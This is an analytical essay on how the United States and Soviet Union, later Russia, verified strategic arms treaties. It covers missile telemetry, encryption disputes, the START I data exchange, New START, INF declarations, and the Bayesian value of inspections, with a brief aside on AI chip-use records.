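The stage has almost no fuel left, so the 10 tonnes are the weight of the empty stage and everything on top of it. If the empty stage weighs 6 tonnes, the remaining 4 tonnes are the throw-weight: the warheads, the mechanism that dispenses them and any penetration aids.

Radar can track a missile's acceleration, but that isn't enough to work out its mass, because a missile with twice the thrust and twice the mass would accelerate the same way. Analysts also need the thrust, which radar can't measure but telemetry can provide. For example, an engine that burns 160 kilograms of fuel a second and expels the exhaust at 2,500 metres per second produces 400 kilonewtons of thrust. An analyst who knows the type of fuel can make a fair estimate of the exhaust speed.

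Subtracting the mass of the empty stage magnifies any percentage error in the total. If the analyst's thrust estimate is 5 percent too high, the calculated mass is 10.5 tonnes and the throw-weight is 4.5 tonnes, which is 12.5 percent too high. This made throw-weight hard to limit tightly, as the two governments discovered in the 1980s.

### Counting warheads in flight

After the last large stage drops away, the dispensing mechanism, a small rocket, carries the warheads onward. It turns, adjusts its speed and releases them one at a time. Suppose it weighs 4 tonnes with its load and has a thrust of 12 kilonewtons, so it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Once it has released a 400-kilogram warhead, the same thrust pushes only 3.6 tonnes, and the acceleration rises to about 3.3. An analyst can look for this kind of rise at each release, and the telemetry may also include the release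 command.

Like SALT II, START I counted simulated warhead releases as well as real ones. Under Article III, a missile that released six warheads and simulated four more releases counted as having been tested with ten, the most the treaty allowed on any missile.

START I also used throw-weight to set a minimum warhead count for some new missiles, including those with a single warhead. The minimum was 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4 tonnes and a 300-kilogram warhead would count as having at least five warheads (1,600 / 300 = 5.3), even if nobody had ever seen it fly with more than one.

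This rule partly closed the loophole that had worried President Carter in 1977. The treaty also capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes. Both rules depended on whether each side could estimate the throw-weight of the other's missiles.

### How the Americans listened

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals for the US government, took charge of American telemetry collection in 1959. Bernard's (2016) NSA history, *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, describes the network the agency built. In the late 1960s the NSA installed a system called HARDBALL on Shemya Island, Alaska, to record signals from Soviet ICBMs coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Ships, aircraft and satellites also collected telemetry. Crews often had little warning of a test, so in 1964 the Defense Department set up a centre to alert them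 all.

After recording a signal, analysts had to establish that it was telemetry and match it to a particular test. Then they had to separate the unlabelled channels and decide what each one measured. If one channel fell to zero just as radar showed a stage separating, for example, an analyst might guess that it measured the pressure in that stage's engine. The numbers were still of little use until someone had worked out the coding and the units. Bernard stresses that no single kind of sensor could answer all the questions about a missile, so analysts had to combine data from several.

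A receiver's location determined which part of a missile's flight it could cover. Telemetry signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground station receives nothing until the missile rises above the station's horizon. A missile at a height of 100 kilometres is above the horizon for stations up to about 1,100 kilometres away. Northern Iran is roughly that far from Tyuratam, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so American stations there could pick up signals while a missile's main engines were still burning. Shemya is about 7,000 kilometres from Tyuratam and could cover only the end of the flight.

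The United States lost its Iranian stations in early 1979, after the revolution and a few months before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. With them it lost a view of the phase of flight most useful for estimating throw-weight, just as it was about to promise to monitor throw-weight limits. Satellites and other stations could make up part of the loss, and the United States could eventually build new stations elsewhere. None of this would help much if the Soviets encrypted the signal, since a new station would receive the same scrambled data as the old ones.

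### "Whenever such denial impedes verification"

The Soviets had already begun to encrypt telemetry. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that they had used a complex code to hide the warheads' data in tests over the Pacific in July 1978. The 1972 agreements mentioned deliberate concealment but not telemetry, though the Americans had raised encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the period.

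The SALT II negotiators settled on a partial ban. Each side could choose how to transmit its telemetry, and could even encrypt it, but neither could deliberately deny the other telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". SALT II did not limit a warhead's accuracy, for example, so a country had a reasonable claim to keep its accuracy data to itself.

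The difficulty was deciding which data the other side needed. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Gromyko in December 1978 to settle the wording. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) reported on 22 December that Gromyko accepted that the Soviet version of the rule created an obligation, and that the commission could consider disputes about it. But Gromyko had not acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification, and he had not directly withdrawn an earlier Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. That claim would have made the rule meaningless.

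On 23 December, Vance tried to get Gromyko to commit himself by telling him that what the Soviets had done in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance (1978) reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. The Americans could later describe his silence as consent, but Gromyko had conceded nothing in writing.

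Even if Gromyko had meant his silence as agreement, the Soviets encrypted another test that same month, this time of the SS-18, while Vance was in the middle of the talks. An aide critical of SALT II helped leak the story to a reporter, according to another press report, *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*. By the end of January the administration had warned Moscow about the practice, the New York Times reported in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979).

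An American officer who had followed the negotiations and decided he could not support the treaty later called the December compromise a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The description is fair because, to prove a violation, the United States had to show that it needed the hidden data and could not get the same information another way. It would have to tell the Soviets which measurements American analysts relied on and where their other sources fell short. If it complained about fuel flow, for example, the Soviets would learn how the Americans estimated the weight of Soviet missiles and could stop broadcasting that measurement.

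Saying nothing specific was no better, because the Soviets could then deny that they had hidden anything important. The administration also had to assure the Senate that it could verify SALT II. The more convincingly it did so, the more easily the Soviets could argue that their encryption did not impede verification.

### The SS-25 and the five percent rule

The dispute became more serious when the Soviets began testing the SS-25 in the 1980s. They had already named the SS-24 as the one new light ICBM that SALT II allowed them, and they said the SS-25 was only a modernised version of the older SS-13. Under the treaty, a missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from the old one's by more than 5 percent. The Americans concluded that the SS-25 exceeded this limit in throw-weight, among other things, while the Soviets disputed the American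 figures for the SS-13.

Unencrypted telemetry might have settled much of this. Without it, the Americans had to estimate throw-weight from radar tracks and whatever telemetry they could still read. A 5 percent error in thrust can by itself produce an error in throw-weight more than twice the permitted change. Encryption therefore mattered a good deal for this rule, though it would have mattered much less for one that analysts could check in photographs, such as the limit on silos.

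According to the official introduction to the SALT II treaty text, President Reagan accused Moscow in 1984 and again in 1985 of breaking its promise to abide by the unratified treaty. His administration's compliance reports to Congress listed encryption among the charges. The Soviets replied that the treaty permitted encryption and that theirs did not impede verification, and they asked the Americans to specify what information they were missing. The Americans refused because they feared revealing what they could collect.

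The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* went further, accusing the Soviets of jamming American satellites during missile tests as well as encrypting their telemetry. It described both as breaches of the 1972 agreements. It attributed the jamming claim to unnamed intelligence experts, so outsiders could not check it. The encryption charge was better founded, but it rested on the general ban on deliberate concealment because the 1972 texts contained no rule on telemetry.

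The American case looks stronger on the substance. A government that wanted to satisfy the other side seems to have had little reason to scramble test data on the missile whose throw-weight was in dispute. But the Soviets could defend themselves using the wording they had signed. Whether encryption "impedes" verification depends on what the observer can learn by other means, and only the observer knows that. The Americans would hardly have wanted to show their evidence to the Soviets, and the consultative commission had no judge who could have reviewed it in confidence.

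### START I bans the practice itself

The START I negotiators dropped the question of whether a practice impeded verification. Article X required each side to take measurements on board during every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM and to broadcast all of them. It also prohibited any practice that denied the other side full access to the data, and named four such practices.

| Banned practice | How it hides the data |
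|---|---|
| Encryption | Scrambles the numbers so that only the owner can read them |
| Jamming | Puts interference on the frequencies the missile is using |
| Narrow beaming | Aims the signal so that only a receiver in a small area can pick it up |
| Encapsulation | Records the data on board, for crews to recover after the flight |

An observer could now complain about an encrypted signal without explaining why it wanted to read it. In July 1991 the two governments each pledged, as a gesture of goodwill, to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their tests 120 days after signing START I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American treaty analysis. The pledge was to last a year or until the treaty entered into force, whichever came first.

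The country testing a missile still decided what to measure, and it could have fitted fewer instruments. But its engineers needed the data at least as much as the other side's analysts did, and flying a new missile with hardly any instruments would have wasted an expensive test. The freedom to choose what to measure would be just as much of a problem in records of AI chip use.

### Tapes, labels and a machine to play them on

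Each side also had to give the other its own recordings of the broadcast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* contains the rules as later amended. The tapes were due within 65 days of the test, a deadline the parties' commission had extended from the original 50. The owner could hand over copies, and could merge recordings from several ground stations provided the result was complete.

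The two countries used different equipment, so each needed the other's playback machines to play its tapes. They demonstrated new playback equipment to each other in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993. Each then agreed to deliver a set to the other and send a team to install it. The supplying country paid for this and had to provide the manuals, though only in its own language. The United States added some related equipment "as a matter of goodwill".

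Along with the tapes, the owner had to provide what the protocol calls interpretive data. This included an explanation of how the numbers were arranged and coded, so that the recipient could separate the channels. The owner had to name the measurements, and explain how to convert them into physical units, only where they were necessary to determine the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated, and when it released its warheads.

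This avoided the SALT II problem. The negotiators had agreed in advance, for all missiles, which measurements the other side was entitled to understand, so neither side had to reveal a gap in its intelligence after a particular test. The owner could leave channels for fuel flow and engine pressure unlabelled, but the recipient would still have any such readings the missile had made and could try to identify them, as analysts had always done.

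The owner also had to calculate an acceleration profile for the whole flight of the missile's stages and dispensing mechanism. The profile had to give at least five values a second, with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared where possible. In the example above, an error of that size in a reading of 40 changes the calculated mass by only about 25 kilograms, so most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the thrust and the weight of the empty stage. The same error is less than a third of the change in acceleration when the dispensing mechanism releases a warhead.

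According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a side whose instruments had failed, leaving it with no relevant measurements, would still have had to supply a profile based on its engineers' estimates. A recipient who found a tape incomplete or unreadable had 45 days to report it, and the owner then had 30 days to explain or send a new copy.

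Under the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, neither side could publish the telemetry it received in the exchange unless the other agreed. Each government could publish its own telemetry.

### Eleven exempt tests a year

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flight tests a year. The maximum was four for any type of missile that had been tested with a dispensing mechanism. A flight that used both encryption and encapsulation counted as two of the eleven.

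The protocol limited the eleven exceptions to data about the front section of the missile, mainly the warheads. The owner could encrypt this data only after the front section had separated from the rest of the missile, and only in tests of types it no longer deployed, plus two tests a year of one current type that it had to name in advance. It could not switch to another current type until it had retired the first.

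Encapsulation had a practical justification. A warhead re-entering the atmosphere heats the air around it into a plasma, a layer of charged particles that blocks telemetry signals, so recording the data and recovering it later may be the only way to learn what happened. The exemption therefore covered only re-entry, except for the American Minuteman II, whose warheads recorded their data throughout the flight and would have been expensive to redesign. If crews recovered the recording, the owner had to hand over a copy.

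Article X also prohibited countries from sending data about the engines through the warhead's transmitter to claim the exemption. None of the exemptions let a country hide the information the other side needed to estimate throw-weight or count releases.

### Why receive a tape of a signal one can intercept?

The tapes could fill gaps left by interception. The Americans could have kept intercepting Soviet signals without them, since the missiles had to broadcast in the clear, but a ship may be out of position, and a ground station cannot receive anything from below its horizon. The country testing a missile has receivers all along its own test range, so its tapes could cover the whole flight, including the early part that the Americans had once monitored from Iran. The labels also kept analysts from mistaking one channel for another.

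The country testing the missile made the tapes and could have altered them. Even a patchy intercepted signal provided a check, because any stretch that both sides had recorded should contain the same numbers. To deceive the Americans, the Soviets would have had to change only the parts of a tape that nobody else had recorded, without knowing for certain which parts those were. They would also have had to make the false acceleration profile agree with the American radar track.

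The treaty made this comparison easier. The parties notified each other of flight tests in advance, which helped them get their receivers into position. If a warhead recorded data during re-entry, its owner had to broadcast measurements from the same warhead before and after re-entry whenever possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, this was meant to help the other side verify that the tapes were authentic.

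The tapes did not replace interception, and a country without its own receivers would have had much less reason to trust the tapes. This is probably also why the negotiators kept the ban on encryption instead of settling for an exchange of tapes alone.

### New START and the argument of 2010

New START kept the exchange but made it much smaller. The two sides were to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to include. The treaty dropped the general ban on encryption, so a country could encrypt telemetry from tests it did not offer for exchange.

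| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Banned if it impeded verification | Banned, with limited exemptions | Allowed on tests outside the exchange |
| Tests with recordings handed over | None | All | Up to 5 a year |
| Who chose the tests | Nobody | Nobody | The side conducting them |
| Limit on throw-weight | Yes | Yes | No |

Interception was still useful under this arrangement. According to the telemetry annex published by the Department of Defense, a side considering offering telemetry from a launch had to state the frequencies and method of transmission in its launch notice. The recipient could then record the flight itself and compare its recording with any telemetry the other side supplied.

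When the Senate considered New START in 2010, critics objected to the loss of data. Russia was developing new missiles, while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so the Americans stood to lose more. Russia could also choose to share telemetry from missiles that the Americans already understood well. Russian officials had complained that the same imbalance made full exchange unfair to them, because they gave away their new designs and got little in return.

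The Obama administration replied that it didn't need telemetry to verify the treaty. New START had no throw-weight limit. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains, rather than assigning a number to each type of missile based on flight tests. Inspectors could check a sample by looking under the nose cones. The administration presented the remaining telemetry exchange as a way to maintain openness.

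This was right as a matter of compliance. If Russia declared that a missile carried three warheads, inspectors could check by counting them, and the missile's throw-weight did not affect whether the declaration was true. But a missile with a throw-weight of 4 tonnes and three 300-kilogram warheads could probably carry more, and Russia could add them if it left the treaty. START I had counted much of that spare capacity through its rules on flight tests and throw-weight. New START did not count it, and telemetry was one of the few ways to estimate it.

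The critics were therefore right that something had been lost, mainly warning about what Russia could do later. The quota of five flights could not restore much of that warning while the country testing the missiles chose which flights to share, and even this limited exchange stopped in 2023. The United States could still intercept whatever Russia broadcast, but outside the exchange Russia was again free to encrypt it.

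## How much confidence did the measures give?

American officials promised the Senate "effective" verification of arms treaties, a lower standard than detecting every breach. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF talks opened in 1981, defined the term at the Senate hearings on that treaty. He said that if the Soviets went beyond the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would be able to detect it in time to respond and so deny them the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

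This standard lets small violations go unnoticed. Three hidden missiles would hardly affect a balance of thousands of warheads, though three hundred might. No monitoring system could have done much better. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had warned in its findings on SALT II that reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty and had sometimes led to underestimates of how fast the Soviets were deploying weapons.

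In the 1970s, officials had called much the same standard "adequate" verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration thought this standard was too weak because the Soviets might break rules even when they gained nothing militarily, and the United States would suffer politically if it appeared to tolerate the violations. When officials testified for particular treaties, though, the two standards looked much alike. Secretary of State James Baker made the difference clearer in 1992 when, according to Hafemeister, he repeated Nitze's definition and added that the United States should also be able to detect a series of small violations, even if they posed no immediate danger.

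The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to specify how many secretly deployed missiles would be significant, and said instead that Moscow had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred the chiefs to set a threshold before intelligence analysts worked out how the other side might cheat. Without a threshold, it was hard for critics to show that a treaty failed the test or for officials to show that it passed.

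The words "in time" are also a problem. New weapons take years to build, so a country caught with a new missile largely developed and partly deployed might be about as well off as one never caught, as Perry (1977) pointed out in *The Faces of Verification*. He also thought slow, small-scale cheating would be the hardest kind to act on, because a democracy needs clear evidence before it pays for an arms build-up.

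### What the two sides exchanged

In New START's first eleven months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, about five a day. Over the same period, the Americans carried out 16 inspections in Russia and the Russians 17 in the United States, about one for every fifty notifications. Most of what each government learned through the treaty therefore came from the other government's own statements, and inspectors checked a small sample of those statements.

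These totals measure how busy the system was. They don't measure how accurate the messages were. The INF Treaty left better evidence on accuracy, because the executive branch sent Congress a list of Soviet violations in March 1993. By the end of May 1991, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, everything they had declared. Along the way the Americans recorded six kinds of violation:

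- The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in circumstances where the treaty did not allow it.
- Their declared data contained errors in the summer of 1988, which they corrected.
- They moved training launchers without giving notice.
- They left two SS-12 missiles at a base that should have had none.
- They briefly parked some SS-20s just outside two of the sites where they were destroying them.
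- For ten days in March 1990, they refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk.

The Americans knew about the 200 movements because the Soviets had notified them. Hafemeister attributed most of the list to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considered none of the six militarily significant. He was not neutral, since he had been on the Senate staff that requested the report and thought it gave far too little space to Soviet compliance. But a government planning to deceive would probably not have reported its own breaches 200 times. The notifications are no evidence either way about missiles that the Soviets never mentioned.

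### Which part of the confidence came from cooperation?

The Senate intelligence committee's 1992 findings give a rough answer for START I. The committee's staff had read a secret National Intelligence Estimate (the joint assessment of the American intelligence agencies) and several hundred other documents. The committee published its main conclusions before the Senate voted.

| What the Americans had to monitor | Confidence in 1992 |
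|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo-based ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | Virtual certainty |
| Number of deployed mobile ICBMs | Adequate |
| Number of warheads to credit to a missile, from flight tests and declared data | High |
| Conversion or destruction of ICBMs, submarine launchers and bombers | High |
| Number of warheads actually on a given missile | Not reliable from intelligence alone |
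| Range, arming and number of cruise missiles on bombers | Relatively low |
| Number of mobile ICBMs not on launchers | Questionable |

Cooperative measures account for little of the confidence shown in the first line. When the committee said the agencies could count these weapons with virtual certainty "under current practices", START I had not yet entered into force. Declared data added names, types and sites to a count that analysts already had.

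The clearest gain was in observing real and simulated warhead releases. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the telemetry rules played a large role in making analysts confident that they could do this. The committee also expected the right to view and measure each type of missile to help substantially, but that counts as inspection because Americans had to travel to see the missiles.

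In September 1990 the Soviets declared that every deployed SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, carried only three warheads. The declaration alone gave almost no confidence. The Director of Central Intelligence acknowledged that his agencies could not tell whether it was true. The committee expected the ten warhead inspections allowed each year to help over time, at least with missiles in silos.

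Confidence was lowest for missiles in storage. The director said "we can neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures. He judged that the Soviets had not run a large programme to store several hundred or more undeclared strategic missiles, but his statements did not rule out a smaller hidden stock of, for example, fifty.

Declared data added the most confidence when the Americans could check it against their own evidence, such as an intercepted signal or a photograph of a base. Otherwise, they had to decide whether to believe the declared figures.

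A good part of the confidence also came from political conditions rather than from verification. The committee wrote that the same gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective. The director doubted that the successor states could organise sophisticated cheating in the middle of an economic collapse.

Confidence also grew with time. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2011 that the United States had counted and monitored Russian missiles for fifteen years and worried much less about hidden ones. Any missile that Russia had concealed before START I would have been ageing by then, probably without proper maintenance. Satellites, data, serial numbers and inspectors all contributed to those records, and there is no good way to tell how much each one added.

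### How many SS-20s were there?

The INF Treaty was an early test of how analysts use a declaration they cannot confirm. In November 1987, Soviet negotiators said they would give up more than 2,900 warheads, almost six times the American total. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987) reported that American officials had expected a ratio of four to one, based on satellite and other intelligence about deployed missiles. The Soviet figure was higher, apparently because it included spares. Within three months, critics in Washington were arguing that the Soviets had declared too few missiles.

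Both reactions arose because American officials were confident of their count of SS-20 launchers but did not know how many missiles the Soviets had for them. They were sure enough of the launcher count to dispute Soviet claims in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts* quoted a State Department official in October 1985 who said that the United States still counted 441 launchers and had seen no sign of the Soviets dismantling any. But the launchers could be reloaded, and the spare missiles were in storage, so analysts had to assume a number of missiles for each launcher. One missile per launcher meant a total of 441, two meant 882, and five, which some indications suggested, meant 2,205. The Soviets declared 650 missiles, or about one and a half per launcher.

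The agencies made different assumptions and reached different totals. The New York City Tribune published the most detailed account on 4 February 1988, and the CIA kept a copy in the file released as *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

| Who held the figure | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| State Department and CIA, 1987 | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
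| State Department and CIA, early 1988 | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, early 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), early 1988 | 1,000–1,200 |

The Tribune relied on unnamed sources, so these figures need some caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* reported similar estimates, about 1,000 from the DIA and a lower number, closer to the Soviet one, from the CIA. The official papers do not settle the matter. In 2012 the CIA released a file titled *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), but it withheld many pages, and the released ones contain no estimate.

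Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican and the treaty's main opponent, used the DIA's figure to argue that the Soviets were already hiding 165 to 300 missiles. He asked President Reagan to suspend the Senate's consideration of the treaty until the agencies resolved their disagreement, and said he feared that officials would tone down the DIA estimate.

The Tribune reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, and asked him to lower his number. He refused because he had no new intelligence that would justify it.

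If the Tribune's figures are right, the CIA and the State Department estimated fewer than 650 missiles before the Soviets declared that number and slightly more afterwards. Raising the estimate was reasonable, since a government hiding missiles would be unlikely to admit to more than its opponent had counted. But once analysts had adjusted their estimate to the Soviet figure, it was no longer an independent check on the declaration.

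The administration replied that hidden missiles would be of limited use to the Soviets even if the count was wrong. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate that because the treaty banned flight tests, the Soviets could not trust any hidden missiles for more than a few years. Nitze had made a broader argument in December 1987. He conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but said they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence detecting it. Without these activities, he argued, the missiles would not amount to a significant force.

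This argument was good for the long run but weaker for the first few years, when 300 hidden SS-20s with three warheads each would have given the Soviets 900 usable warheads. The House Intelligence Committee had just finished a three-year study that cast doubt on American monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns* reported that the committee listed large stocks of undeployed missiles among the gaps in monitoring.

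The Soviets destroyed 654 SS-20s, the last in May 1991 with an American inspection team present (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). If the DIA's estimate of 1,000 had been right, nearly 350 would still have been in the Soviet Union. The 1993 compliance report did not list a hidden stock of SS-20s among the violations. This makes the lower estimates more plausible but does not prove them, because successfully hidden missiles would not have been reported either.

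### Seventy-two missiles outside the data

The SS-23 case went worse for the Americans. The Soviets declared 239 of these shorter-range missiles and had to destroy them by 1 November 1989. A few months later, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of some SS-23s of its own. The United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia or Bulgaria had any. The three countries had 72 between them, so the Soviet declaration had covered about 77 percent of the 311 missiles now known to have existed.

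Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force. It could also cite the treaty's wording, which required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, since the three allies were not parties. The Americans argued that several articles, read together, banned transfers after signature. The Soviet reply did not fully answer this argument, because the two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987 and it entered into force only in June 1988.

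In September 1991 the American government found that the Soviets had concealed a programme of cooperation with their allies and had "negotiated in bad faith". It also found that they had probably violated the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles.

The Americans had made this easier for the Soviets. According to Hafemeister, the Americans had not asked about such programmes during the negotiations, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. A direct question would have forced the Soviets either to disclose the 72 missiles or to lie, which the Americans could later have proved.

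The treaty still meets Nitze's standard in this case, because seventy-two short-range missiles were of little military use to Moscow by 1990, when it was losing control of the countries that held them. American monitoring deserves no credit for that. Satellites, exchanged data and inspectors all missed the missiles for more than two years after the signing, and the Americans learned of them because one of those countries disclosed them publicly. The monitoring clearly failed the standard that Baker set out in 1992, under which the United States should detect marginal violations too.

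### What is a clean check worth?

The SS-23s were never at a declared Soviet site, so checks at those sites could not have revealed them, however many succeeded.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is cheating, then compares the country's declarations with satellite images of its declared bases. If the country is honest, there is a 98 percent chance that everything will match, with the other 2 percent allowing for mistakes in its records. If it is cheating, there is still a 40 percent chance that everything will match.

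Now imagine 1,000 countries like this one. A hundred of them cheat, and 40 of those pass the check. The other 900 are honest, and 882 of those pass. Of the 922 countries that pass, 40 are cheats, which is 4.3 percent. In symbols:

P(cheating | clean) = (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.043

A clean check has cut the observer's suspicion by more than half, but this assumes that a cheat would leave some trace at a declared base. If every cheat hid its extra weapons at undeclared sites and kept its declared bases in perfect order, 98 of the 100 cheats would pass. They would make up 10 percent of the 980 countries that pass, the same share as before the check, so the observer would have learned nothing.

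The truth probably lies in between. If half of all cheats would use declared bases, 69 cheats would pass, and the observer's suspicion would fall to 7.3 percent. More checks of the declared bases would lower it further, but not below about 5.3 percent, because the 50 cheats that avoid those bases would remain among the 900 honest countries. To reduce suspicion below that level, the observer has to look outside the declared bases.

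The starting figure matters just as much. An observer who begins at 50 percent, as a critic like Helms might have, would still be at 29 percent after the first clean check, even under the favourable assumption. Two senators could therefore accept the same evidence and disagree about the treaty. The intelligence committee's remark about the fall of the Soviet Union was in effect about this starting figure.

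Sloppy records make a failed check weaker evidence of cheating. With the original numbers, a failed check means a 77 percent chance of cheating. If honest countries pass only 70 percent of the time, because their clerks make errors and their units forget to send notices, that chance falls to 18 percent. This is a practical reason for the treaty procedures for correcting notices and asking for clarification, which kept honest errors rare enough for a real discrepancy to stand out.

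### The sceptics' case

Critics of the INF Treaty raised the problem of undeclared sites. An opinion article of January 1988, also in the CIA file, questioned the use of inspecting agreed sites when Moscow might be breaking the treaty at others, and complained that the Soviets themselves had supplied the numbers of Soviet weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* concluded from the early evidence that probably nobody could verify the agreement with confidence. Helms had gone further in a 1985 letter to Reagan, treating the Soviet data base for SALT II as deception and suggesting that the CIA was covering for it.

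The critics were right on the narrow point that a state chooses what to include in its declaration. The SS-23 case showed that a state could leave out nearly a quarter of the missiles of one type.

Supporters could answer that a false declaration still creates difficulties for the government that makes it, even if the data do not expose the hidden weapons. Any photograph of an extra missile contradicts its signed statement, and it has to keep the hidden weapons away from every declared site and do without the tests and training that Nitze mentioned. The Congressional Research Service says this makes cheating more complicated and more expensive.

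The January 1988 article also complained that the Soviets could simply aim some of their SS-25s at the targets that the SS-20s had covered, which was legal. This weakened the case for the treaty's military value, but it also helps the article's opponents, because the Soviets had little reason to hide SS-20s, at great political risk, when permitted missiles could do the same job.

The strength of this reply depends on the weapon. Ballistic missiles need large crews, special vehicles, maintenance and occasional flights, so a hidden force deteriorates or is detected. The reply is much weaker for a weapon that needs none of these and works as well after five years in a warehouse as when new.

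Supporters also pointed to the Soviet record. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an American general who told the Senate in 1985 that the Soviets had complied with the large majority of their treaties. This record is a fair reason for an observer to start with less suspicion, but using it as evidence about hidden weapons is circular, because well-hidden violations would have looked like compliance.

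### Why not simply show more?

More access would have closed some of these gaps. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments often refuse it. Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to check that the other complies. The openness this requires can make a country less secure, for example by showing an attacker where its weapons are. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would have preferred one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman count the Cold War among their cases.

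According to Perry, the United States insisted on inspection in nearly every negotiation from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviets usually called it an excuse for espionage. The talks on strategic weapons could succeed once the Americans agreed to rely on their own satellites. Those satellites had already photographed the Soviet silos, so a treaty limiting silos revealed little that the Americans didn't already know.

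The later treaties fit less neatly, because the parties found ways to allow checking while exposing less. An observer needs to know how many launchers there are, but not where they are now, which is what an attacker needs. START I provided the number and restricted information about current locations. The Americans learned a mobile launcher's route only after its journey, and each request for an open display could cover no more than a tenth of the force. These limits are roughly what one would expect from governments worried about targeting. They also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed, and that careful rules on timing and sampling can make a treaty possible where full openness would be too dangerous.

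But targeting does not explain everything the parties kept closed. The United States wanted permanent monitors at the Soviet plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, which would have made it much harder to build a missile in secret. The Soviets resisted, although a monitor at the gate of a motor plant would have learned little about where finished missiles were deployed. The Americans gave way in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief American negotiator admitted that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was producing or storing extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites.

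American officials had other reasons for secrecy. They excluded bombers and cruise missiles from the telemetry rules because they wanted to operate their bombers freely and protect their lead in cruise missile technology. They rejected a right to inspect anywhere at any time because the Soviets would have had the same right in the United States. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that, before START I entered into force, American agencies had held more than 60 mock inspections and staff visits at their own installations to prepare for Soviet visitors, partly to learn what to hide. The committee also pressed the administration to protect the trade secrets of private companies that inspectors might visit.

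Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore holds up best if "security" includes technology, commercial secrets and freedom of action as well as the location of targets. Two of the lowest levels of confidence in the committee's 1992 findings were for stored mobile missiles and cruise missiles, and both can be traced to access that one side or the other had refused for such reasons.

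## What was lost when the exchanges stopped?

Between 2020 and 2026 the United States and Russia gave up nearly all of the cooperative measures, while their satellites went on working much as before. This makes the value of the measures easier to judge, because any information analysts lost in those years had probably come from cooperation.

Inspections stopped first, in 2020, because of the pandemic. The United States and Russia kept exchanging data and notices until February 2023, when President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He accused the United States of trying to get into Russian nuclear facilities while seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". In March, Russia declined to provide its six-monthly data, and the United States then withheld its own. Fortune (2023) reported that a State Department spokesman said the United States was withholding its data to encourage Russia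 to return to compliance.

From 1 June 2023 the United States also withheld telemetry and its notices about the status and location of missiles and launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The United States did publish its totals, as of 1 March, for the categories the treaty limits, but like the 1979 memorandum, these gave no locations.

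New START expired on 5 February 2026. Some notices had continued through the suspension because they came under other agreements. The two countries still warned each other of ICBM and SLBM launches under a 1988 agreement, and in 2023 the United States said it was also still giving notice of major nuclear exercises. The treaty's expiry did not by itself end these arrangements, but launch notices do not help either country read the other's encrypted telemetry.

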